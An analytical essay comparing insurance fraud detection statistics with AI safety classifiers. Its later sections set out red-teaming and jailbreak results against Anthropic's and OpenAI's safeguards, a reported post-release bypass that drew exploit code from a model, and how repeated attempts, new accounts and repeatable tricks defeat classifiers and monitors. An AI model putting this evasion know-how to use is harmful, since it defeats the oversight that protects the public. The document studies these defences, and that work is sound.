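| Explanation | Frauds attempted | Detection rate | Frauds caught | Other cases counted | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
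| Starting point (2023) | 240,000 | 35% | 84,000 | 4,100 | 88,100 |
| More fraud | 269,000 | 35% | 94,300 | 4,100 | 98,400 |
| Better detection | 240,000 | 39% | 94,300 | 4,100 | 98,400 |
| Wider counting | 240,000 | 35% | 84,000 | 14,400 | 98,400 |
| Much more fraud and worse detection | 377,000 | 25% | 94,300 | 4,100 | 98,400 |

In the last row, fraudsters have learned to avoid the detector, and its detection rate has dropped by more than a quarter. The industry would still report a 12% rise in detected fraud, which many readers would take as good news.

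Admiral reported an even larger increase, with the value of the fraud it detected rising 71%, from £50.9 million in 2024 to £86.8 million in 2025. It attributes this both to customers exaggerating their claims and to its own improved detection methods, but doesn't say how much each contributed. If attempted fraud rose 20% by value, for example, the share Admiral detected must have risen by 42%, say from 30% to 43%. Better detection could explain the whole increase only if Admiral had previously caught less than 59% of the fraud it faced, since it can't catch more than 100%. Nobody knows the earlier rate, so this limit rules out very little.

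New software at one insurer can also raise the industry total enough to look like a national trend. If Admiral reports to the ABI on the same basis, it accounts for £36 million of the industry's £160 million increase. Other insurers have announced record totals too. *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026) reports 4,359 fraudulent claims over 12 months, averaging about £25,000 each. Without knowing how many claims Zurich received and investigated, we can't tell whether its detector had improved.

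A fall in the total is just as ambiguous, because blocking fraudulent applications for cover can also prevent claims, as it may have done at Aviva. Across the industry, detected application frauds rose by 24% in 2025, or by about 164,000 if the ABI has not revised its 2024 figure of 684,800. That increase could account for the whole 2025 fall in detected claims fraud if, for every 63 extra applications insurers blocked, they prevented one fraudulent claim that they would have caught.

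### Asking insurers how much they miss

In 2009, the ABI asked ten insurers that together covered over half the market, along with several loss adjusters and other organisations, how much fraud went undetected. It turned their answers into ratios of undetected to detected fraud, then ran 10,000 simulations that applied randomly chosen ratios to the detected totals. The central estimate for 2008 was £1.9 billion of undetected fraud, on top of £730 million detected. By this estimate, insurers were catching 27% of fraud by value, up from 23% in 2006.

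The apparent improvement comes entirely from the multipliers. At a detection rate of 23%, insurers miss about £3.35 of fraud for every £1 they catch, and at 27% they miss about £2.70. If the interviews had produced the same multiplier both times, the estimated detection rate would have been 23% in both years, however much more fraud insurers had caught. The estimate therefore reflects what people in the industry believed, like the survey in which many claims managers thought that edited photographs often go undetected.

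The ABI argued that the 10,000 repetitions partly compensate for errors in measurement. Repeating the calculation can show how much the answers varied, but it won't correct the error if everyone the ABI interviewed guessed too low. The brief first treats rising hit rates as evidence that insurers had become better at choosing which claims to investigate, and later as a possible sign that the recession was producing more fraud. Both may be true, but we can't distinguish between them using the hit rate alone.

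The brief calls undetected fraud "by definition, not measurable". This is too pessimistic, because random audits of unsuspected claims would uncover some of it.

### Models that learn only from investigated claims

Missing labels affect the detector as well as the statistics about it. An insurer trains its model on investigated claims but uses it on every new claim, and the resulting selection bias can be large.

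Suppose an experienced adjuster reviews 1,000 claims with the same red flag and picks 100 for investigation, partly because of things that never reach the database, such as a claimant who sounded rehearsed on the phone. Investigators find fraud in 30 of the 100. Of the 900 claims the adjuster let through, 45 are fraudulent. A model trained on the investigated claims would estimate a 30% chance of fraud for claims with this flag, when the true figure is 7.5%.

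Ayuso, Guillén and Pinquet (2007), in *Selection bias and auditing policies for insurance claims*, tried to correct this without random audits. Their method, a bivariate probit model with censoring, uses two equations:

audit the claim if *a*(*x*) + *u* > 0

the claim is fraudulent if *b*(*x*) + *v* > 0

Here *x* stands for the claim's recorded features, *a* and *b* are weighted sums of those features, and *u* and *v* cover everything not recorded. The insurer sees the result of the second equation only for claims that the first selects for audit. If *u* and *v* tend to be high together, adjusters are picking up real signs of fraud that the database lacks, so audited claims are more likely to be fraudulent than unaudited ones with the same recorded features. The method estimates this correlation together with the weights and lowers the predicted fraud risk accordingly.

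Suppose adjusters audit 5% of claims in busy weeks and 20% in quiet weeks, and the claims are similar in both. In busy weeks, 40% of the audited claims are fraudulent, so audits find fraud in 2% of all claims. In quiet weeks, 20% of the audited claims are fraudulent, so audits find fraud in 4% of all claims. The extra 15% of claims audited in quiet weeks therefore contain the additional 2 percentage points of fraud, which means about 13% of them are fraudulent. The remaining 80% of claims looked less suspicious to the adjusters, so their fraud rate is probably below 13%.

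Ayuso and colleagues found that the correction removed the overestimate of fraud risk that a single equation produces. The results were close to those from random auditing, but somewhat unstable, because they depended on which variables went into the equations. The example suggests why small changes in the variables can change the estimate a lot. Any fraud rate from zero to 13% among the unaudited claims would fit the data, so the estimate depends on the shape assumed for the distribution of *u* and *v*.

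The correction is a poor tool for detecting adaptation because it estimates the risk of unaudited claims from audited ones. It works best if the frauds that adjusters miss are milder versions of the ones they catch. A ring using a scheme no adjuster suspects produces no audited examples, so there are no data on the scheme for fitting the equations. Random audits would eventually include some of the ring's claims.

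### Why some investigations should be random

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied an insurer that uses a model to choose which claims to investigate and updates the model after each investigation. They proved that if the choice depends only on information the model already has, the insurer can update the model as though the claims had been chosen at random. The bias described above does not arise in this case, because the adjuster's unrecorded hunches play no part in the choice.

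The model can still fail to learn if the insurer always investigates the claims with the highest scores, because the insurer keeps collecting the same kind of evidence and never tests the low scores. In Revelas and colleagues' simulations, the model didn't reliably learn the correct weights under this strategy, however many claims the insurer investigated. They propose drawing claims at random with probability proportional to the fraud score, so that a claim with a 40% score is 40 times as likely to be investigated as one with a 1% score. With this strategy, the model learned the correct weights in the simulations.

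The cost can be high when fraud is rare. Suppose an insurer can investigate 100 of these 10,000 claims, and its scores happen to be right:

| Fraud score | Number of claims | Investigations, highest scores first | Investigations, random in proportion to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| 10% | 900 | 0 | 41 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 0 | 41 |
| Frauds found | | 40 | 12 |

Few managers would accept a fall from 40 detected frauds to 12, but the insurer can combine the two strategies. If it used 90 investigations on the highest-scoring claims and chose the other 10 claims at random, it would still find about 37 frauds and would learn something about the other two groups every month.

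Revelas and colleagues also assume that the signs of fraud never change, so their simulations show that a model can fail to learn even when fraudsters don't adapt. Adaptation makes the problem worse, because an insurer that never investigates low-scoring claims has no way to find out that fraudsters have learned to get low scores.

### A random sample of unsuspected claims

Dionne and colleagues needed honest claims to compare with fraudulent ones, and how they found them gives a rare look at what a working insurer misses. Claims handlers at a European car insurer had referred 857 files to its special investigation unit, which classed 673 of them as established or suspected fraud, a very good hit rate of 79%. Dionne and colleagues then drew about 1,000 files at random from claims the insurer didn't think were fraudulent. Of these, 945 appeared clean and 55 contained some indication of fraud.

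That is 5.5% of the unsuspected claims. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a percentage gives a 95% interval of

5.5% ± 1.96 × √(0.055 × 0.945 / 1,000),

or about 4% to 7%. The interval covers only the luck of the draw. If the researchers had examined every unsuspected claim in the same way, the share with some indication of fraud would probably have been in this range.

The count of suspicious files doesn't measure how many claims were fraudulent. Honest claims often contain red flags, so some of the 55 suspicious claims were probably honest. A carefully prepared fraud may leave no sign in the file, so some of the other 945 may have been fraudulent. These two errors matter more than sampling error. Suppose a company's investigators confirm 1,000 frauds among 100,000 claims. If 5.5% of the other claims were fraudulent, the company would be catching 16% of all fraud, or 13% to 20% allowing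 for sampling error. If only one in five of the suspicious files were fraudulent, it would be catching 48%.

The 55 files also show how selection bias gets into a model. Dionne and colleagues excluded them from both the fraudulent and honest groups when they estimated which red flags mattered. This was reasonable, since nobody had established whether the files were fraudulent. But the 67% detection rate in their calibration therefore describes frauds like those the insurer's staff had already recognised. The model might do much worse on frauds that had aroused no suspicion.

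It also can't show a trend, because it is a single sample from one insurer. A second sample five years later, with each file reviewed the same way, would have been far more useful for studying adaptation than a larger first sample.

### Medicare's yearly random review

Each year, Medicare's Comprehensive Error Rate Testing programme draws a random sample of tens of thousands of claims and requests the medical records behind them from doctors, hospitals and suppliers. Reviewers check whether each payment followed Medicare's rules, and the programme uses the results to estimate how much of all spending was improper. The estimate was between 6% and 8% of payments for fiscal years 2019 to 2024.

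Improper payments include not only fraud but also underpayments, honest coding mistakes and necessary care that the doctor documented badly. Missing or inadequate paperwork is the most common problem. If a doctor forgets to sign the order for a test that the patient did have, the whole payment can count as improper even though nobody deceived anyone.

The review can also miss deliberate fraud, because the provider supplies the evidence. A reviewer who saw only the paperwork might have approved ambulance rides for the supposedly bedridden patients whom video showed walking. To catch this kind of fraud, Medicare would have to contact or visit a random sample of patients, which costs more and intrudes on people who are ill.

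So the error rate isn't a fraud rate, or even an upper limit on one. Changes in it are also hard to interpret. If fraudulent companies learned to produce better paperwork, the rate would fall while the fraud became harder to detect.

### Published figures and what insurers keep private

None of the published series would let an outsider measure how quickly a fraud detector loses accuracy. The ABI's totals and insurers' announcements count only detected fraud. Italy's regulator publishes enough data to calculate a rough hit rate but not a detection rate. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers, publishes data on each company. Its *General insurance value measures data 2024* covers how often customers claim, how many claims each insurer accepts, the average payout and the number of complaints. But a refused claim may fall outside the policy rather than be fraudulent,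 and the FCA warns that companies may not have reported home insurance acceptance rates comparably. The complaint numbers might help show whether stricter screening was hurting honest customers.

Medicare's review has the right design, a random sample every year, but it doesn't measure fraud. To estimate missed fraud, an insurer would need to take a random sample each year of the claims its detector had passed and investigate them thoroughly enough to find fraud.

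The number of audits required is manageable. When fraudsters learn to avoid the invented insurer's red flags, its detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, and the number of frauds among its unflagged claims rises from 4 in 935 to 12 in 943. A larger insurer with the same rates would have to audit about 1,850 unflagged claims each year to have an 80% chance of detecting this change at the 5% significance level. It would expect to find about 8 frauds in the year before the change and 24 in the year after. At the €280 per audit that Dionne and colleagues used, this would cost about €520,000 a year, compared with €13 million for audits under their best policy. Detecting a smaller decline would take many more audits.

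Some insurers may already do this privately. British insurers don't routinely publish how many claims their software flags, how many they investigate, when they change a threshold or retrain a model, or what they find when they check unflagged claims. They have good reason to hide the thresholds and red flags, because fraudsters could use them to avoid detection. Publishing an overall detection rate would help fraudsters much less, since it doesn't reveal which claims get through, although a very low rate might encourage more people to attempt fraud.

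A regulator could collect the results confidentially and publish only an average. Twenty insurers could then split the random audits, doing about 93 each. The average would show whether detection was getting worse across the industry, but it could easily hide one company's failing detector.

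## How AI safety classifiers have performed against determined users

In red teaming, authorised attackers try to defeat an AI company's safeguard, and the company reports how long they took and how far they got. None of the insurers discussed so far ran a comparable test by inviting people to submit false claims and then publishing how many it paid. The most detailed red-teaming results concern Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

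### How Anthropic builds the classifiers

Insurers train fraud models on past investigations. Anthropic starts with a list of rules, which it calls a constitution, for what its classifiers should allow and block. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Claude then helps write many example requests and answers for every category in the rules. Anthropic translates examples into other languages, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds harmless queries from a contractor. For the 2025 version, Anthropic used this data to train two classifiers. One read the user's request and the other read Claude's answer as it appeared, and either could block the exchange.

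This method avoids the long wait for labels that insurers face, because every example comes with its label. Anthropic can also respond to a new jailbreak by changing the rules and generating new examples. But the classifiers learn only about dangers that someone thought to describe, in forms that Claude and its developers came up with, and how much this matters becomes clear only when people try to get around them.

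### The 2025 bounty and public challenge

Anthropic first offered outsiders up to $15,000 to break a prototype. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

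Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing power and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4% and increased computing use by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of its classifier-guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

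Anthropic's summary of the challenge lists 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of work. Those 339 are the people who got past at least one question, out of 13,960 who tried. This means about 2.4% of users got at least one answer that the automatic grader rated as detailed enough to be harmful. Only one entry was clearly universal, but someone who already knows most of what they need may want only one answer, and for them the 2.4% is more relevant.

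Anthropic points out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions in it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers. But a real attacker has the advantage of more than a week to work, and doesn't tell Anthropic what worked.

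### Judging the whole exchange at a lower cost

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next system. Further red teaming had shown that checking requests and answers separately was a weakness. "Heat it gently for 20 minutes" could be part of a soup recipe or of instructions for causing harm, depending on the question. The first change was to add an exchange classifier, which evaluates each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. With this change, the safeguards needed about 50% more compute than the 2025 design.

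To reduce computation, the researchers put a classifier that needed less compute in front of the more demanding one, much as insurers use software to choose which claims people will read. The first classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% to the second. Because it didn't refuse any requests itself, it could flag many harmless ones without annoying users.

In the final system, a linear probe replaced the cheap classifier. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it calculates thousands of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

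*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*.

Here the *a*s are the activations, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. A high *z* means the exchange looks harmful. This is the same kind of arithmetic as a simple fraud score, applied to the model's internal activity instead of a claim form. The model has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier takes 8 billion.

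The researchers made two changes to the usual way of training a probe. They averaged its score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd word couldn't block an answer. They also gave more weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, because each label applies to a whole exchange, even if only the end is harmful. Suppose half of the training exchanges that open with a certain general chemistry question later turn dangerous. Ordinary training would teach the probe that the opening is 50% likely to be harmful, even though the question is harmless. The added weight lets the probe pass the opening and react later.

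The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. When its score passes a threshold, a second classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, therefore reads the exchange too. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.7, because the classifier's score outweighs the probe's. Combining the two works well because they tend to make different mistakes, unlike the general-purpose models that Tan and colleagues tested on fake photographs.

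### What the 1,736 hours of red teaming found

Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack each version of the system with eight questions about weapons. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table compares the versions, starting with a rebuilt copy of the 2025 design.

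| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

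The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk method, which took 30 hours to find. No one got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Four methods had reached that level against the 2025 design, after an average of 27 hours each.

The researchers report a 40-fold cut in compute relative to the exchange classifier, the version that uses the most. Relative to the 2025 design, the cut is about 29-fold. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

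The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, a fall of 87%. The fall is just under a third when compared with the rebuilt 2025 design, which refused 0.073% of traffic. Both intermediate versions refused less traffic than the final one.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker, because it rests on so few successes. If red-teamers had found high-risk vulnerabilities as often as they did in the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the rate for the two classifiers in sequence, the expected number is 1.7, so finding one is almost no evidence of improvement. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, since one person makes many similar ones. The questions, the rewards and the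 Claude model being protected also changed between some of the tests. The results support the claim that Anthropic made the safeguard run on much less compute without making it noticeably weaker, but they don't firmly establish that it became stronger at the last step.

Results also depend on who is attacking. The bounty participants also found no universal jailbreak in the version with two classifiers in sequence, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, soon after Anthropic announced the final system, the UK government's AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

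The 0.05% comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that ended on 1 January 2026. The system ran as a shadow deployment, scoring traffic in the background without blocking anything, so users had no reason to adapt to it. The figure counts all flagged requests, some of which may have been harmful, so it isn't quite a false-positive rate. At that rate, the system would flag about 500 of every million requests, but the researchers don't report how many of the flagged requests were harmful.

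### A bypass after release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers to block requests related to cyberattacks as well as weapons. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations. When the classifiers block a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In its launch assessment, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. It judged that breaking the safeguards would be extremely difficult but not impossible.

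Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the breach was minor because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model that Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. The argument also relies on what the company calls a safety margin, which means setting the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. A jailbreak can then unlock a task inside the margin without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic had a commercial reason to call the breach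 minor, but others can check what the less capable models can do. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the models returned on 1 July. This shows that a company can close a known gap within weeks, far faster than an insurer can usually confirm a fraud. The 99% figure applies to one technique that the developers had already studied, so it does not indicate how well the classifier will handle the next one. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

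False positives had been a problem from the start. SecurityWeek reported early data in which up to 5% of sessions switched to the older model. That is a much higher rate than 0.05% of requests, although a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers covered more topics.

Anthropic then adjusted the safeguards several times. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but still barred work that could help or harm, such as virology and toxicology. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin against cyberattacks because the model was more capable, but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It had found no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe category.

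These changes make the number of blocked requests a poor measure of how users behave. Biology blocks fell by 85% in August because Anthropic changed what it blocked, but someone who saw only the count might conclude that people had stopped asking dangerous questions or had learned to disguise them.

The latest version keeps both kinds of safeguard. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos. If more legitimate specialists move to Mythos, Anthropic can make the classifiers for everyone else stricter without blocking as much legitimate work.

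### OpenAI's results and government tests

OpenAI also trains its models to refuse, screens their use with classifiers, and later analyzes suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell by about four-fifths. This drop reflects changes to the model more than to the classifiers around it, some of which read internal activations as Anthropic's probe does.

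OpenAI retests each new model on jailbreaks from earlier rounds, for the same reason that insurers should keep old frauds in their test data. But resisting old jailbreaks is easier than resisting people who are looking for new ones. OpenAI also ran new automated attacks on Astra. The system card, OpenAI's published account of the model's testing, describes Astra as significantly more robust, including in longer interactions. *Path to Astra* gives no success rate for the new attacks.

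A model can score well on such tests by refusing too much. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and made fewer unnecessary refusals. OpenAI still expected the cyber safeguards to hinder users more at launch than it ultimately intends, including people who defend computer systems.

Government testers can compare companies and have no product to sell. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of leading models since November 2023. The time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). Every system was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, and protection varied between companies.

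The 40-fold increase shows real progress, but one determined person could still spend several hours on an attack. Several hours is also much less than the 30 hours for the one high-risk method against Anthropic's final system, which wasn't even universal. The institute's red-teamers are specialists, which probably explains part of the difference. The gains were also uneven. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* notes that vulnerabilities remained, particularly outside heavily defended areas such as biological misuse.

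### Misuse reports, bans and returning users

A user who keeps rewording a refused request leaves a record that both Anthropic and OpenAI use. In 2025, Anthropic described how it could monitor traffic for people who repeatedly set off the classifiers and investigate them. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests and uses more context in its monitoring. Astra may therefore refuse a request from one person that it would answer for another.

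The threat of losing access makes it riskier for users to test what gets through, as the threat of an investigation does for a claimant. How much riskier depends on how easily someone can return under another name. A person who loses an ordinary account may need only a new email address and payment card, whereas an organisation with verified access to Mythos has much more to lose.

Anthropic publishes threat intelligence reports about misuse of its models, and it promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* to give the US government advance copies. These reports, like the court cases on staged collisions, can show that a particular person changed methods after a refusal, but they can't show how often this happens.

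A count of banned accounts would be as ambiguous as the British totals for detected fraud, and several accounts might belong to one person. It would be more informative to know how many banned users return, how long the company takes to recognise them, and what they do differently the second time. Neither *Redeploying Fable 5* nor *Path to Astra* gives figures for bans or returning users.

### Effort to a first jailbreak and the missing detection rate

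Most of the red-teaming results measure how much work finding a first universal jailbreak takes. OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 had the same aim. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), it offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get all five test questions answered from a fresh conversation without triggering moderation. Effort is worth measuring because many people who would spend an hour looking for a jailbreak wouldn't spend a month.

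The time needed to find a jailbreak is a limited measure of risk, because a method that may take 30 hours to find can be copied from a website in minutes. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for this by including how easily people can obtain the method. Its other criteria are how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of harmful task it unlocks, and how much skill an attacker needs to use it.

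Even a successful jailbreak may produce poor answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with the other. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the second attack left the model little better than guessing. The researchers worry about the gap between the two results because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

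A test may also find no universal jailbreak because it was too short. The 2025 public challenge produced one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 1,000-hour bounty would have about a three-in-four chance of finding none. SecurityWeek reports that Fable 5's external bounty ran for over 1,000 hours without finding one. This is encouraging, but it would be quite likely even if Fable 5's classifiers were no harder to beat than those of 2025.

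None of these tests measures the detection rate in real use, which is the share of actual users' harmful requests that the safeguards catch. Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate it, and neither do *Redeploying Fable 5* and *Path to Astra*. The flag rate can't replace it because it leaves out the harmful requests that the classifier misses. Suppose that the classifier flags 500 requests in every million and 18 of them turn out to be harmful. It caught 90% of the harmful requests if users sent 20 per million, but only 9% if they sent 200. The company would see the same 500 flags and 18 confirmed cases either way.

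Without that rate, outsiders also can't tell whether the classifiers lose accuracy as users learn. Red-teaming results from different years can't settle this, because the companies changed the models, questions, rewards and classifiers between tests. The AI Security Institute's timings come closest to showing a trend, but if its red-teamers got better at finding jailbreaks over those two years, safeguards improved by more than the 40-fold increase suggests. The timings measure what specialists can do in a test, so they can't show whether ordinary users are getting harmful requests past the classifiers more often than they did a year ago.

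## Which lessons from insurance carry over to AI safety classifiers

AI companies and insurers both lack a good measure of what their detectors miss. Some authors see a deeper similarity between AI safety and older kinds of screening, which is that adversaries adapt to both. *Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse* treats fraud and abuse detection as one problem because in both, an adversary produces the data and tries to evade detection. Attacks keep changing, so old training data goes stale, and attackers hide the examples a classifier needs to learn from. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes jailbreaks as a new case of the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security, with new attacks appearing almost daily.

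The comparison is also open to doubt. Lunghi and colleagues argue that common methods of attacking classifiers work badly against payment systems. Each attempt can use up a stolen card, the thief may learn only later that investigators have blocked it, and he can't see some of the features the classifier uses. Someone typing requests to a chatbot faces few of these obstacles. None of these works compares AI safety classifiers with insurance claims, so that comparison is an inference.

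| | Insurance claim | Request to an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | A policy, a plausible loss and weeks of waiting | Seconds of typing and a small usage fee |
| Identity and penalty | A name, an address and a bank account, with some risk of prosecution | Often just an email address and a payment card, with the likely penalty a lost account |
| Feedback to the attacker | Slow and ambiguous | An answer or a refusal within seconds |
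| Whether anyone learns the truth | Sometimes, because investigators can check whether the loss happened | Rarely, because the company sees the text but not what the user does with it |
| Harm from one miss | Usually limited to the payout | Usually none, but possibly many deaths |

The last row affects where a company should set its threshold. The European car insurer that Dionne and colleagues studied broke even on an audit when the probability of fraud was 22%. Suppose that wrongly refusing a request costs $1 in lost value and that answering a harmful one causes $100,000 of damage on average. The company should then refuse whenever the probability of harm exceeds about 1 in 100,000, even though nearly everyone it refuses near that threshold is harmless. This may be why some companies use wide safety margins. Adam Gleave, co-founder of the research group FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's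 *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that Claude Fable 5 treated his question about how sake ferments as a biology risk and passed it to an older model.

Cybercrime resembles insurance fraud more than weapons do. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* suggests that a company could keep cybercrime damage below $100 million by preventing more than 100,000 harmful queries. That is $1,000 per query, close to the European insurer's average claim of €1,284. An insurer can accept some losses of this size, and perhaps a society can too. But Redwood wrote when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were the leading models, and a query to a current model could lead to much more damage.

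### How repetition changes the odds

A fraud ring needs its claims to keep passing. At the 67% detection rate in Dionne and colleagues' calibration, the chance that three fraudulent claims all pass is 0.33³, or about 4%. One detection can end the scheme if it leads investigators to the other claims.

Someone who wants a single dangerous answer has much better odds. If a classifier misses 1% of harmful attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

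1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

This classifier catches 99% of attempts, compared with the insurer's 67%, but the attacker needs to succeed only once and loses nothing when he fails. A claimant in the same position would have a 70% chance of getting at least one of three claims paid.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but a method that fails once will often fail again. If 1% of users had a method that always worked and the others had no working method, the classifier would still miss 1% of attempts, but a user who tried 100 times would have only a 1% chance of success. Insurance claims can also be linked in this way, since a ring whose paperwork always fools the insurer will get all three claims paid. Learning between attempts raises the chance of success. If the miss rate were 1% for the first 50 attempts and 3% for the next 50, the chance of at least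 one success would rise to 87%.

The next table shows how account bans change these odds. The company bans an account at its third blocked attempt, and each attempt still has an independent 1% chance of success. The $5 price for a new account is invented.

| Rule | Cost of about 100 attempts, besides usage fees | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| No bans | Nothing | 63% |
| Bans, with new accounts at $5 | $170 for 34 accounts | 64% |
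| Bans, with a $500 deposit that the user forfeits | $17,000 for 34 accounts | 64% |
| Bans, with an identity check that limits each person to one account | Not possible | 3% |

Even the last rule doesn't solve the problem if many people try. Among 1,000 people with one account each, about 30 would succeed.

A company has more chances to catch an attacker who needs many answers. In Redwood's example, building a biological weapon takes 100 queries, and human reviewers can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of all biology queries. If each harmful query has a 5% chance of reaching them, the chance of catching the user before he finishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A weak monitor can therefore be very effective if one detection leads to a permanent ban and a report to the police. If he needed only ten queries, the chance of catching him would fall to 40%.

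Independent errors matter here too, because a trick that fools the monitor once may fool it 100 times. Redwood proposes using several monitoring models and randomly leaving out or rewording parts of the text, so that the same trick doesn't always work. Red teams who know the general design would then try to get about 50 varied harmful queries past the monitors.

Redwood also considers the objection that, with more than 200 people trying, one will succeed by luck. If each person has a 99.4% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is about 69%. Redwood proposes shutting the service down or greatly improving the monitoring once more than three investigations into attempted weapons are open. This should work if the attempts are spread over time, since nearly all of the early ones would trigger an investigation. It would work much less well if many people started at once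 with the same new jailbreak.

### Measuring evasion in time

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a company could convert red-teaming results into an estimate of risk. Their central equation is

*p*after(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*before(*r*/*Q*).

Here *r* is the number of harmful requests the attacker needs answered, *Q* is how many he makes per day, and *E*(*r*) is the time he spends evading the safeguards. The two *p*s are his chances of causing large-scale harm after a given time, with and without safeguards. Suppose an unprotected model would give a novice a 10% chance of success after 100 requests and 20 days. If evasion takes another 30 days, he needs 50 days to reach the same 10%, and anyone unwilling to spend that long gives up earlier, with a lower chance of success. Dionne and colleagues treat deterrence in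 much the same way, with people differing in how much it takes to deter them.

Clymer and colleagues test bans separately, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts can't spend much time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the company tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their results. A different team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

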